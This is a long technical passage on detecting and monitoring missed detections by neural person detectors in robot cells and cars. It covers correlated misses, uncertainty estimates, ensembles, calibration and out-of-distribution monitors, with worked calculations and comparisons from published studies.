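A miss that lasts for a single image is easier to notice, because the box vanishes and comes back. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) defines such a miss as a dip in score between two images that each score at least 0.5. A program that tracks objects from image to image can flag the gap while it is happening. *Failing to Learn* (2017) treats a tracked object with no matching detection as a suspected miss. This works only if the detector has found the object before.

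The nine-image calculation by Kurzidem and colleagues starts from their miss rate of about 25% and assumes that the images are independent. Misses that last across several images undermine that assumption. The causes they found fall into occlusion, unusual poses and unexpected appearance, and all three can easily last longer than the 0.9 seconds that nine images take at ten images a second. Tying a shoe takes several seconds. A carried box can hide a worker from one camera for most of the walk across the cell. A fire protection suit stays on for the whole visit and is equally unusual in the images from all three cameras.

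Kurzidem and colleagues chose additional camera views for occlusion and conventional motion detection for unusual poses. For unexpected appearance, they suggest more varied training images. The motion detector can pick up a crouching worker who moves, but it may not react to someone lying still, and it also responds to carts. Combining images over time helps most with random errors, the other kind of error they describe, which usually come from noise in the data.

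Even a few people whom the detector consistently misses make a long run of misses far more likely than independence would predict. Suppose that 1% of people are undetectable in every image, and that the detector misses the other 99% independently from image to image, at a rate that keeps the total at 25.18%. The chance of missing someone nine times in a row is then about 1%, almost all of it from the undetectable group. With full independence it would be 0.0004%, about 2,500 times lower. Going from nine images to twenty would make almost no difference if the 1% stayed undetectable throughout.

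*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) uses a similar model for cars, in which each object is either detectable or not and can switch between the two states from one time step to the next. In one example, a laser-based detector loses a distant car for three time steps and then finds it again. Before the misses, the tracker, the software that follows objects over time, put the probability that the car existed at 99.9%. If the tracker treats misses as independent, with a 5% chance each, that probability drops to 11% after three misses. If it allows for lasting misses, the probability drops only to 87.5%.

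The benefit in Motro and Ghosh's full test was small. Adding the detectable state raised a standard tracking score from 86.4 to 86.6 for a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 for a weaker one. They suggest that the strong detector gained little because their tracker already handled occlusion separately. The model also cannot help with an object the detector has never found, since there is nothing to track.

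The nine-image result is a probability per sequence, not a rate per hour, so counting encounters gives a fairer comparison with PL b. If ten people an hour approach the arm, the limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour allows a dangerous miss in at most one encounter in a million. If the detector missed 1% of people throughout their approach, and each of those misses were dangerous, there would be one dangerous miss every ten hours, which is 10,000 times the limit.

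### When a miss becomes dangerous

However, many misses are harmless. The 25% figure is based on people in single images, and the test set has about three people per image. The arm may stop for one person while the detector overlooks another, or a second camera may find a person the first one missed. The image-level rate therefore does not measure how often the arm would have kept moving towards someone.

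The car tracker in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) keeps an object in memory through short gaps in detection and drops it after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses then lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) derives the count for a car travelling at 40 km/h with a laser scanner that delivers ten scans a second. Once the tracker has dropped the stopped car, the moving car stops braking and may accelerate. In the worst case, an interruption of 0.48 seconds, which rounds up to five scans, makes a crash unavoidable. A collision therefore takes at least 14 misses in a row, or 1.4 seconds, so two separate runs of nine misses would be harmless.

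The number would be different for a robot cell. In 1.4 seconds, a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.2 metres, which may be the whole distance to the arm. The allowance of nine misses also applies only after the detector has found the person, and a worker who comes in behind a tall box may never have been in the tracker's memory. Even if the detector has found a worker and the arm has stopped, the detector may miss the worker when they kneel to pick up a screw. After nine misses the tracker drops the worker, and an arm that restarts automatically could begin to move.

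*Hardware faults that matter* (2022) uses another rule, which tolerates gaps. A miss counts as persistent if it occurs in at least 10 of 15 consecutive images. At 30 images a second, the 15 images correspond to a critical reaction time of about half a second. The rule is meant to be adjusted to each application.

Salay and colleagues also show how to calculate a crash rate from misses in single scans. Their detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary scans, and they used 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If misses are independent, the chance of a dangerous sequence, meaning at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 scans, is then about 1 in 87,000. For crowded scenes they had only 67 scans. The measured miss rate was slightly lower, at 4.5%, but allowing for sampling error raised it to 11% and the chance of a dangerous sequence to about 1 in 500. Fairly small changes in the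 miss rate per scan can therefore change the risk by a factor of more than a hundred.

Their final bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per scan. At 36,000 scans an hour, that comes to 0.008 crashes per hour, or one in about 126 hours of driving. They cautiously count every sequence of 14 or more misses as a crash, but they also assume that misses are independent, which is optimistic. Salay and colleagues write that this assumption suits typical cars, while a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in every later scan too.

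Salvi and colleagues used single photographs in their test, where consecutive misses cannot be counted, so they called a miss hazardous if the object was in a marked region ahead of the car. Their results imply that the detector missed something in more than a third of the images, but that only about 0.5% of the images, roughly a dozen, contained a hazardous miss. Their proposed monitor flagged about 4% of the images with any miss and none of those with a hazardous one. A dozen images are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that coverage of all misses can differ from coverage of hazardous misses.

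## Confidence scores, ensembles and other uncertainty estimates

Many methods for estimating a network's uncertainty began in image classification, where the network always outputs a class and the method only has to estimate how far to trust it. A person detector may output no detection where a worker is standing, and most of these methods handle that case poorly.

### Noisy images and missing training data

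Uncertainty has two main sources. Data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from problems in the input, such as sensor noise, motion blur, or a worker whose lower half is behind a pallet. More training images do not remove it, because the information is missing from the input image. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from too little training data. A detector trained on almost no images of people in fire protection suits has high model uncertainty about them, and a few thousand such images would reduce it.

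Data uncertainty and model uncertainty have different remedies. A second camera or better lighting helps with the half-hidden worker, and further training helps with the suit. According to *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022), methods that read uncertainty directly from the network's output mostly capture data uncertainty, while methods that vary the network and compare the results typically approximate model uncertainty.

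For object detection, Henne, Gansloser and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, separate label uncertainty (whether the object is a person or a cart) from spatial uncertainty (where the edges of the box are). Both apply only when the detector has produced a box.

### The raw score and its entropy

The simplest estimate uses the scores the detector already produces. If cₖ is the score for class k, the uncertainty of a box is

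u = 1 − max cₖ

A box whose highest score is 0.9, for "person", has an uncertainty of 0.1. Calculating this takes almost no computation.

Entropy takes all the classes into account. For probabilities pₖ that add up to 1, it is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

With two classes, person and cart, a split of 0.9 to 0.1 gives an entropy of 0.33, and an even split gives the maximum of 0.69.

Many detectors score each class separately, so their scores need not add up to 1. Engineers can convert them to probabilities that do with the softmax function, which exponentiates the network's raw outputs and divides each by the total. The result depends only on the differences between the raw outputs, so its entropy reflects how the classes compare with each other and not whether any object is present. Suppose a detector with 80 classes gives a raw output of 0 for "person" and −6 for every other class. Its score for "person"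 is 0.5. If all 80 outputs fall by 2, the score drops to 0.12, but the softmax probability of "person" stays at 84% and the entropy doesn't change.

Neither measure helps much where the detector reports no box. *Increasing Trustworthiness of Edge AI by Adding Uncertainty Estimation to Object Detection* (Hofstätter, 2025) uses YOLO11n, a small, fast detector that produces 8,400 candidate boxes per image, each with its own scores. In principle, a monitor could read the uncertainty of every candidate. But a candidate on bare floor scores close to zero for all classes, so its uncertainty by the first formula is close to 1, and a candidate on an overlooked worker has much the same values. A monitor that raised an alarm on such values would therefore do so constantly.

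### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. Neural networks are often overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this after training by dividing the raw output z by a constant T:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Temperature scaling divides the detector's raw output z by a constant T before the sigmoid function converts it to a score. If z = 2.2, the score is 0.90 without scaling and 0.75 with T = 2. Engineers choose T using labelled images held out from training. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the output, and isotonic regression replaces the formula with a non-decreasing step function fitted to the data.

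The usual measure of success is the detection expected calibration error. Boxes are grouped by confidence, and the error is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct boxes, weighted by the number of boxes in the group. If a group of 100 boxes has an average confidence of 0.90 and 75 are correct, its gap is 15 percentage points.

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) compared these corrections in *Query2Uncertainty* on a detector that locates road users and obstacles in 3D from six car cameras. They fitted each correction separately for each object class using normal images, then also tested it on images with simulated bad weather and sensor faults.

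| Correction | Error on normal images | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3% | 10.3% |
| Platt scaling | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.4% |

On corrupted images, even the best of these corrections left an error almost as large as the uncorrected detector's error on normal images. Beemelmanns and colleagues then adjusted each correction by how closely the detected object resembled the network's training data. With isotonic regression, this lowered the error on corrupted images only slightly, to 7.2%.

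Calibration makes a score easier to interpret, but it gives a monitor little new information. Temperature scaling never changes the order of box scores within a class. In the example above, an alarm for scores below 0.75 after scaling flags exactly the same boxes as an alarm for scores below 0.90 before scaling. The calibration error also ignores missed people. A detector that finds one worker in ten can be perfectly calibrated if its few boxes are right as often as their scores indicate.

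### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the network does not depend on any single connection. Engineers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same image through the network several times and compare the slightly different outputs.

Let pᵢ be the class probabilities from run i, p̄ their average over n runs, and H the entropy. Then:

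total uncertainty = H(p̄)

data uncertainty = (1/n) Σ H(pᵢ)

model uncertainty = total − data

Four runs on a box that could contain a person or a cart might all give 0.5 for "person". Total uncertainty is then 0.69, and all of it is data uncertainty because every run gives the same ambiguous score. If two runs give 0.99 and two give 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and total uncertainty is still 0.69. But each score is close to 0 or 1, so data uncertainty is only 0.06 and model uncertainty is 0.64.

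Computing time grows with the number of runs. If only the last layers use dropout, software can save some of this time by computing the earlier layers once and repeating only the last ones. This also limits how much the predictions can differ, because every run starts from the same image features.

Repeated runs can reveal a worker whom a single run might miss, for example by detecting the worker in three runs out of fifteen. But all the runs use the same trained weights, so if those weights respond poorly to a brown coat against a brown pallet, most or all of the runs may miss the worker.

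### Deep ensembles and how to match their boxes

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately, usually on the same data but from different random starting weights. The formulas for dropout also apply to the members' outputs. An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computing and memory of a single network. According to *VOLTA* (2026), a 2022 comparison by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori found that ensembles separated data uncertainty from model uncertainty better than Monte Carlo dropout and two other methods.

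Comparing the answers of ensemble members is harder in detection than in image classification, because each member returns its own list of boxes and the software must first work out which ones refer to the same person. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) uses a common procedure that sorts the boxes from all members by confidence and takes them one at a time. A box joins an existing group if it has the same label and overlaps the group by an intersection over union of more than 0.7. Otherwise it starts a new group. Each group should then correspond to one object.

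The overlap limit can cause the software to count one person as two or merge two people into one. Suppose two members each draw a box 100 pixels wide around the same worker, but one box is 25 pixels to the side of the other. The overlap is 0.6, so the software counts two objects, each found by one member. Now suppose two workers stand close together, with their boxes offset by 15 pixels, and each member finds a different worker. The overlap is 0.74, so the software merges the boxes and reports one worker on whom both members agree. Beemelmanns and colleagues had this second problem in street scenes with closely spaced cones and barriers, where merging made it hard to obtain reliable combined detections.

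After grouping the boxes, the software must decide how to treat a box that only one member found. Yang and colleagues multiply the highest confidence in the group by the share of members that contributed. If only one of five members finds a crouching worker, with a confidence of 0.8, the combined score is 0.16. At a threshold of 0.3, the software discards the box, so the ensemble misses a worker whom one of its members found. Beemelmanns and colleagues remove every box that has no match.

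Both rules make sense for a benchmark, since a box that the other ensemble members do not confirm is often a false detection. In tests by Yang and colleagues, scaling the score by the share of members that confirmed the box cut the calibration error from 13.4% to 10.4%. Unconfirmed boxes are valuable to a monitor, however, because they can mark places where another network detected a person and the main detector returned nothing. Few other uncertainty signals can reveal such a miss.

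*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three voting rules for combining the detections of an ensemble's members. The affirmative rule keeps every box, the consensus rule keeps boxes that at least half the members found, and the unanimous rule keeps only boxes that all of them found. Only the affirmative rule keeps the detection of the crouching worker, but it also keeps every member's false detections, each of which could stop the arm in the robot cell.

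With the affirmative rule, a designer can describe the second network as part of the detector or as its monitor, and the arm stops for the same boxes either way. In the first description, the ensemble has fewer misses than the original detector, while in the second, the original detector still has all its misses and the monitor catches some of them.

### When every member misses the same person

Nagao and Machida give the example of two detectors run on a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detect the person, but only one detects the bicycle. A voting rule can still accept the bicycle, but no voting rule can recover the dog because both detectors missed it.

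Disagreement between ensemble members cannot reveal a person whom every member misses. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses the standard deviation of the members' scores for a stop sign as a proxy for uncertainty. For a worker whom one member in five scores at 0.8 and the others at zero, the same calculation gives 0.32. If all five score the worker at zero, the standard deviation is zero, as it is for bare floor.

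An ensemble therefore catches fewer errors the more often its members fail together. Software engineers had the same problem when they asked separate teams to write the same program, hoping the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson showed in 1986 that the versions often failed on the same inputs. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarises the later theoretical explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone, so failures coincide however separately the teams work. The worker in the brown coat is probably one of these hard inputs.

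Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured the correlation between the errors of neural networks trained to classify small pictures of characters and everyday objects. They varied the training data, the architecture and the starting weights. Even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation close to 0.60, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that the networks always fail together.

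A short calculation shows what such a correlation would do to monitor coverage. Suppose a detector and a second network each miss a share p of people, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The second network then finds this share of the people the detector misses:

monitor coverage = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)

At the 25% miss rate that Kurzidem and colleagues measured, a second network with independent misses would catch 75% of the detector's misses. If the two networks' misses had a correlation of 0.60, it would catch 30%. Improving both networks would help little at that correlation, because coverage could not exceed 40% even if their miss rates were close to zero. ISO 13849-1 requires at least 60% even for "low" coverage. To reach 90% coverage with a miss rate of 5%, the correlation would have to be about 0.05 or lower.

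The value of 0.60 comes from small classification tasks and may differ for person detectors, so a designer would have to measure it for the specific networks and site. Several ensemble members can also catch more misses than one. But the experiments suggest that correlated errors are hard to avoid. When Gottschalk and colleagues trained groups of networks to make different errors, they could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks became worse. Giving the networks data from different simulated sensors reduced the correlation more effectively, although not to the level of independent systems.

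Many ensembles also share parts to save computing time. Yang and colleagues used the same image encoder, the part of the network that turns pixels into features, for all five members of their ensemble. If the encoder's features leave out a worker, all five members miss the worker, and comparing their outputs does not reveal the error.

### Evidential learning

Evidential learning aims to separate ignorance from ambiguity in a single run. As *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) explains, the network's outputs set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. For each of K classes, the network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ, which is never negative. Then:

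αₖ = eₖ + 1

S = Σ αₖ

probability of class k = αₖ / S

u = K / S

With two classes, person and cart, 18 units of evidence for "person" and none for "cart" give an S of 20, a 95% probability of "person" and an uncertainty of 0.1. With 9 units for each class, the probability falls to 50%, but the uncertainty stays at 0.1 because the total evidence is the same. With no evidence for either class, the probability is also 50%, but the uncertainty is 1.

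In theory, this could distinguish floor that the network confidently classifies as empty from a region it cannot classify, if "background" were a class with its own evidence. The version Hofstätter tested has no background class and multiplies one overall amount of evidence by the detector's ordinary class scores. Where all the scores are close to zero, there is almost no evidence for any class and the uncertainty is close to 1, whether the region is bare floor or contains a worker the detector missed.

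The method adds very little computing time, but the network has to learn how much evidence to output. Hofstätter notes that the results depend heavily on the architecture, training procedure and training data.

### Predicted variance of the box

The methods so far mainly concern the label. To estimate spatial uncertainty, engineers let the network predict a variance σ² for each coordinate along with the coordinate itself. If x is the predicted position of an edge and x₀ the true one, training minimises

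(x − x₀)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

The first term penalises errors more heavily when the predicted σ is small. The second term increases with σ, which discourages the network from predicting a large σ every time. If the predicted edge is 10 pixels off, the loss is 13.2 for σ = 2, 2.8 for σ = 10 and 3.9 for σ = 50, so the loss is lowest when σ matches the network's typical error.

Predicting the variance works considerably better than deriving it from several runs, at least in the street scenes that Beemelmanns and colleagues tested. They measured how often the true position lay inside the predicted intervals and averaged the gap between the stated and actual percentages. For the centre of the box, the average gap was 4.4 percentage points with predicted variance, 28.9 with an ensemble of six and 35.9 with Monte Carlo dropout. Temperature scaling for each class reduced the gap for predicted variance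 to 1.7 points, but it rose to 3.8 on corrupted images.

*Ev-YOLO* (2026) applies evidential learning to each edge of the bounding box in a small detector. On every dataset, its uncertainty estimates separated errors from correct detections better than the unmodified detector did, and the separation improved on unfamiliar data. Detection accuracy hardly changed.

A robot can use spatial uncertainty directly. If σ for the box edge nearest the robot corresponds to 20 centimetres, the controller can treat the worker as 40 centimetres (2σ) closer than the box indicates. That might cover an outstretched arm that the box cuts off, if the network has learnt to increase σ in such cases. It does not help when the detector draws no box around a worker, and Beemelmanns and colleagues calculated their figures only for boxes that matched a real object.

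### The TU Wien comparison

Hofstätter's thesis at TU Wien, the Vienna University of Technology, tests the main approaches side by side on the same detector. He started from a ready-trained YOLO11n and built four versions:

- The plain version uses one minus the highest class score.
- The ensemble has three classification heads, the final layers that assign class scores, on one shared network.
- The dropout version runs a single classification head 15 times.
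- The evidential version has an extra output for the amount of evidence.

He trained each version once on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from European cities, and once on KITTI, a set from Karlsruhe. He then tested them all on four datasets with different conditions: Cityscapes images with artificial fog, Cityscapes images with artificial rain, and two large and varied collections, BDD100K and nuImages. The objects were road users and, in one collection, traffic lights.

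Each cell in the table gives the average over the four test sets, first for training on Cityscapes and then for training on KITTI. Mean average precision is the standard score for detection quality, and recall is the share of objects the detector found. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen correct box has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows speed on a graphics processor.

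| Version | Mean average precision | Recall | Separation | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 0.278 / 0.252 | 0.255 / 0.130 | 0.901 / 0.898 | 715 / 787 |
| Three-head ensemble | 0.264 / 0.249 | 0.233 / 0.125 | 0.827 / 0.794 | 518 / 573 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.273 / 0.257 | 0.250 / 0.130 | 0.824 / 0.800 | 213 / 216 |
| Evidential | 0.278 / 0.252 | 0.253 / 0.130 | 0.897 / 0.891 | 718 / 735 |

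The plain score separated correct from wrong boxes best after both kinds of training. The evidential version came close, while the ensemble and dropout were clearly worse. When the detector was trained on Cityscapes, a monitor set to accept 95% of the correct boxes also accepts 51% of the wrong ones with the plain score, 53% with the evidential version, 72% with dropout and 74% with the ensemble.

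Dropout was also by far the slowest, handling 7 images a second on an ordinary server processor, compared with 16 for the ensemble, 19 for the evidential version and 21 for the plain one. At 7 images a second, a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 23 centimetres between images. Hofstätter concludes that complex methods often fail to beat the plain score, and he does not recommend his ensemble or dropout versions for real-time use.

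The result is weaker evidence against ensembles in general than it looks. All three heads share the rest of the network and score the same candidate boxes, so no head can propose a box in a place the others did not consider. The versions also calculate uncertainty differently. The plain score uses the detector's separate class scores, while the ensemble and dropout use entropy after a softmax, which discards the overall level of the scores, so some of their disadvantage may come from the formula rather than from running several heads or repeated passes. Hofstätter adds that fog, rain and new cities mostly increase data uncertainty, whereas ensembles and dropout should be strongest on unfamiliar kinds of object.

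### Comparisons on other detectors

Yang and colleagues obtained better results for ensembles. They used a transformer-based detector, a newer design without a fixed grid of candidate boxes. Their ensemble had five members with separate decoders, the part of the detector that proposes and places the boxes. On Cityscapes, the ensemble reduced the calibration error from 11.8% to 9.8%, and dropout reduced it to 10.9%. In artificial fog, the error fell from 17.1% to 12.1% with the ensemble and to 14.6% with dropout. Detection quality improved slightly on normal images. The decoder took 53 milliseconds per image with the ensemble, compared with 11 for the single detector. Dropout took only 18 because the software processed all five runs in parallel.

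Beemelmanns and colleagues tested the same two methods on three-dimensional street scenes, and both made the camera-based detector worse. Its calibration error rose from 8.6% to 9.1% with an ensemble of six and to 9.5% with dropout. Its mean average precision fell from 38.3% to 33.2% with the ensemble and to 36.9% with dropout. The researchers attribute this to box matching in crowded scenes, so an ensemble might do better in a cell with three well-spaced workers than on a busy street.

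Detectors also differ in how much their uncertainty changes on unfamiliar images. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) compares results on ordinary photographs with results on unusual depictions of the same kinds of object, such as tattoos. On the unusual depictions, detection quality fell by about 76% for Faster R-CNN and 69% for RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector. The average entropy of Faster R-CNN nearly doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57, while that of RT-DETR and a large YOLO model barely changed. An entropy alarm that works on one detector may therefore fail to trigger on another, and a manufacturer who replaces the detector has to test the monitor again.

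### Doubt about boxes and doubt about empty floor

These methods are reasonably good at measuring uncertainty about boxes the detector has produced. This has limited use in a robot cell, because a box labelled "person" already stops the arm, whatever its uncertainty. Measuring the uncertainty of such a box could at most help to avoid an unnecessary stop. It improves safety mainly in two situations. If a box labelled "cart" might contain a worker, high uncertainty can justify stopping. If a worker is near the edge of a zone, a large variance can justify treating the worker as already inside.

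Low confidence in existing boxes can also be a sign that the detector is missing people elsewhere in the image. If fog lowers the scores of all the detected workers, the detector has probably become more likely to miss others. But this sign is available only when the detector has found someone, and the most dangerous moment may be when a single person walks into an empty cell.

These methods provide very little information about people for whom the detector outputs no box. Only methods that compare several lists of boxes can reveal a missed person, and only if at least one network or run has found that person. Published figures seldom show how often this happens, because the usual measures of uncertainty start from the boxes. In Hofstätter's test, the plain score achieved a separation of 0.90 after training on KITTI, but the detector found only 13% of the objects, and the 87% it missed had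 no influence on that figure.

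## Detectors of unfamiliar input

Unlike most uncertainty estimates, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which flags unfamiliar input, can work without bounding boxes from the person detector. Engineers first describe the training images in numbers. During operation, the OOD detector describes each new image in the same way and raises an alarm if it lies far from the training images. If somebody in a fire protection suit walks into the robot cell and the training data contained no such suits, the OOD detector might stop the robot arm even though the person detector returned no boxes.

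Detecting unfamiliar input helps only to the extent that the person detector's misses occur on unfamiliar images. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) doubt that they do, and argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that monitors should detect errors rather than novelty.

### Distance from the training data

Comparing raw pixels works poorly because moving the camera by a few centimetres changes almost all of them. Most methods instead use features, which are the numbers that a layer inside the network computes from an image. Each image becomes a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the training images form a cloud.

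The simplest score is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the centre of the cloud. It treats all features alike, although some vary much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x holds the features of the new image, and μ holds their averages over the training data. The covariance matrix S describes how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An image that differs from the average by 10 in only one of them is at a Euclidean distance of 10, whichever feature it is. Its Mahalanobis distance is 10, which is very unusual, if the difference is in the first feature, but only 1 if it is in the second.

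Engineers calculate μ and S once, after training. For classification, they often calculate them separately for each class, and the monitor then measures the distance to the network's predicted class.

A single centre can mislead. If half the training images show the hall in daylight and half show it under lamps at night, the average lies between the two groups, where there may be no images at all. The nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem:

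dₖ(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖

where x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training image. With k = 10, an image counts as familiar if at least ten training images lie near it. The monitor has to store the features of the training images and search them for every new picture.

### Energy, activation ranges and reconstruction error

The energy score uses the network's raw class outputs zₖ:

E = −ln Σ exp(zₖ)

Energy is high when no class has a high raw output. In the earlier example of a detector with 80 classes, a raw output of 0 for "person" and −6 for each other class gives an energy of −0.18. If all outputs fall by 2, the energy rises to 1.82, but the softmax probabilities do not change.

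In image classification, weak outputs for every class suggest an unknown object, because every picture shows something. In a detector, most candidate boxes lie on background, where weak outputs are normal, so bare floor, an unknown machine and an overlooked worker can all have high energy.

Activation-range monitors watch individual neurons. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, record the output hᵢ of each neuron i on training images and calculate its average μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. The expected range is

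μᵢ − kσᵢ ≤ hᵢ(x) ≤ μᵢ + kσᵢ

With k close to 2, about 95% of a neuron's training values should fall inside its range. Even a familiar image will therefore push some neurons outside their ranges, so the score is the share of monitored neurons that are outside.

An autoencoder is a separate network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It learns only from familiar images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. For an image with n pixel values xⱼ and a rebuilt version x′ⱼ, the reconstruction error is

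error = (1/n) Σ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²

The squared error is averaged over the whole picture, so a small person has little effect on the result. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the alarm threshold is 0.004. A crouching worker who fills 1% of the picture, with an average squared error of 0.1 there, adds only 0.001 to the average. If new lamps cause an error of 0.07 in every pixel, the average is 0.0049 and the alarm goes off, even though the detector may still work well.

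### Setting the threshold

These methods are attractive because engineers can set the threshold without examples of unfamiliar input. They run the monitor on familiar images kept out of training and choose a threshold that few of those images exceed.

Hashemi and colleagues used 500 street images to calculate the neuron ranges and another 100 for calibration. For each new image, they calculated a p-value, the share of calibration images with a score at least as high. They set the alarm threshold at 5%. On 100 other familiar images, the monitor raised 3 or 6 false alarms, depending on which network layer it checked.

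At ten images a second, a 5% rate means 1,800 flagged images an hour, which is far too many for a robot. Flagging one image an hour would mean a rate of 1 in 36,000, and 100 calibration images are too few to set that threshold because the p-value moves in steps of 1%. The procedure also controls only how often the monitor flags familiar images. It gives no information about how many of the detector's misses the monitor will catch.

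### Many objects in one picture

The methods above were first developed for classification, where each image has one label. Hashemi and colleagues explain the problem with applying them to detection. A street image with a car and a pedestrian would count towards the expected ranges for both classes, but the pedestrian may fill only a small part of the image and affect only a few neurons. In the next image, the pedestrian may be somewhere else and affect different neurons. The ranges for "pedestrian" would therefore mostly reflect road and buildings.

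They dropped the classes and kept one range per neuron for all images. This needs only one check per image, but the monitor then responds mainly to the general scene. An unfamiliar background can trigger it even when the detector has boxed every person, and a missed worker in a familiar hall may not trigger it.

They tested the monitor on PolyYOLO, a detector trained on Cityscapes street scenes. The ranges in the table cover the two layers they monitored.

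| Test images (100 of each) | Images that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes, unchanged | 3–6 |
| Cityscapes, mild noise | 7–9 |
| Cityscapes, medium noise | 91–92 |
| Cityscapes, strong noise | 100 |
| KITTI, another set of German street scenes | 100 |
| A2D2, street scenes from Audi | 100 |

Mild noise hardly raised more alarms than no noise, although it already made the detector miss many objects. Hashemi and colleagues consider mild noise less critical because the detector still found large objects, but a worker in the far corner of a cell appears small. Every KITTI and A2D2 image raised an alarm. This perfect novelty detection does not necessarily improve safety, since the monitor may have reacted to a different camera or picture shape. Hashemi and colleagues did not count the detector's misses on these images, so the monitor coverage is unknown.

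### Novelty and error

Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is right:

D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the true answer. A perfect monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. The definition depends on the particular network, so retraining changes the scope, whereas novelty depends only on the task and the training data. Their work mostly concerns classification. For a person detector, the designer would first have to decide what counts as right, for example a box around everyone in the inner zone.

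Novelty is also hard to define. In one example, brightening a set of small photographs cut a network's accuracy by about 13%, but it still classified more than 80% correctly. Someone has to decide whether the brightened photographs count as unfamiliar, and that decision affects how good a novelty detector appears. It is usually much easier to determine whether the network classified a photograph correctly.

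Even with a clear boundary, a perfect novelty detector will let through any error the network makes on a familiar image. To measure how often this happens, Guérin and colleagues simulated one. They paired each of three collections of small images with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine contained new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained deliberate attacks on the network. They tested two network designs, for a total of 54 scenarios. Since they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could reject exactly those and count the remaining errors.

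For new kinds of objects, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. For altered images and attacks, it missed a larger share of them and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

The 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on all images of new objects. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of 10,500 errors, or 95%. In a test with 10,000 familiar images and only 100 images of new objects, it catches 100 of 600 errors, or 17%. Most research tests contain a large share of unfamiliar images, while a camera in a robot cell may record very few in a month.

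At best, a novelty detector's monitor coverage equals the share of the person detector's misses that occur on unfamiliar images. Many of the causes of misses that Kurzidem and colleagues found, such as a carried box that hides the body, can occur in a familiar hall. In a 2026 test, novelty scores barely flagged missed people on familiar data.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether they measured detection of novelty or of errors. Outside-the-Box, which encloses the training features in the smallest boxes that contain them, caught the most errors but did not stand out at detecting novelty. A buyer who chose a monitor by its novelty score could therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

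One of their remedies, which takes almost no effort, is to remove the training images that the network itself gets wrong before fitting the monitor. One of their networks got 127 of 50,000 wrong, and such images tend to be outliers that stretch the boundary of what the monitor accepts. For a simple version of Outside-the-Box, removing them raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the average share of alarms that were justified stayed at 68%.

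### Conditions that nobody labelled

The case for novelty detection is that engineers can count errors only on images that somebody has collected and labelled, and new scenes will occur after testing. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, argue that recording and training on every possible scenario is infeasible, so a safety-critical system has to recognise the ones it cannot handle.

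Guérin and colleagues also recommend including unfamiliar images in the tests, as long as monitors are scored by the number of errors they catch. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to judge a monitor, since the same methods can be used to detect unfamiliar images and to catch errors.

A novelty alarm can also be useful when it catches no individual miss. A measured miss rate applies only while operating images resemble the test images, as TR 5469 requires. If the owner repaints the hall or replaces the camera, a rising novelty score is a reason to test the detector again. The monitor can do this by comparing a day's images with the training data, without having to judge each image correctly.

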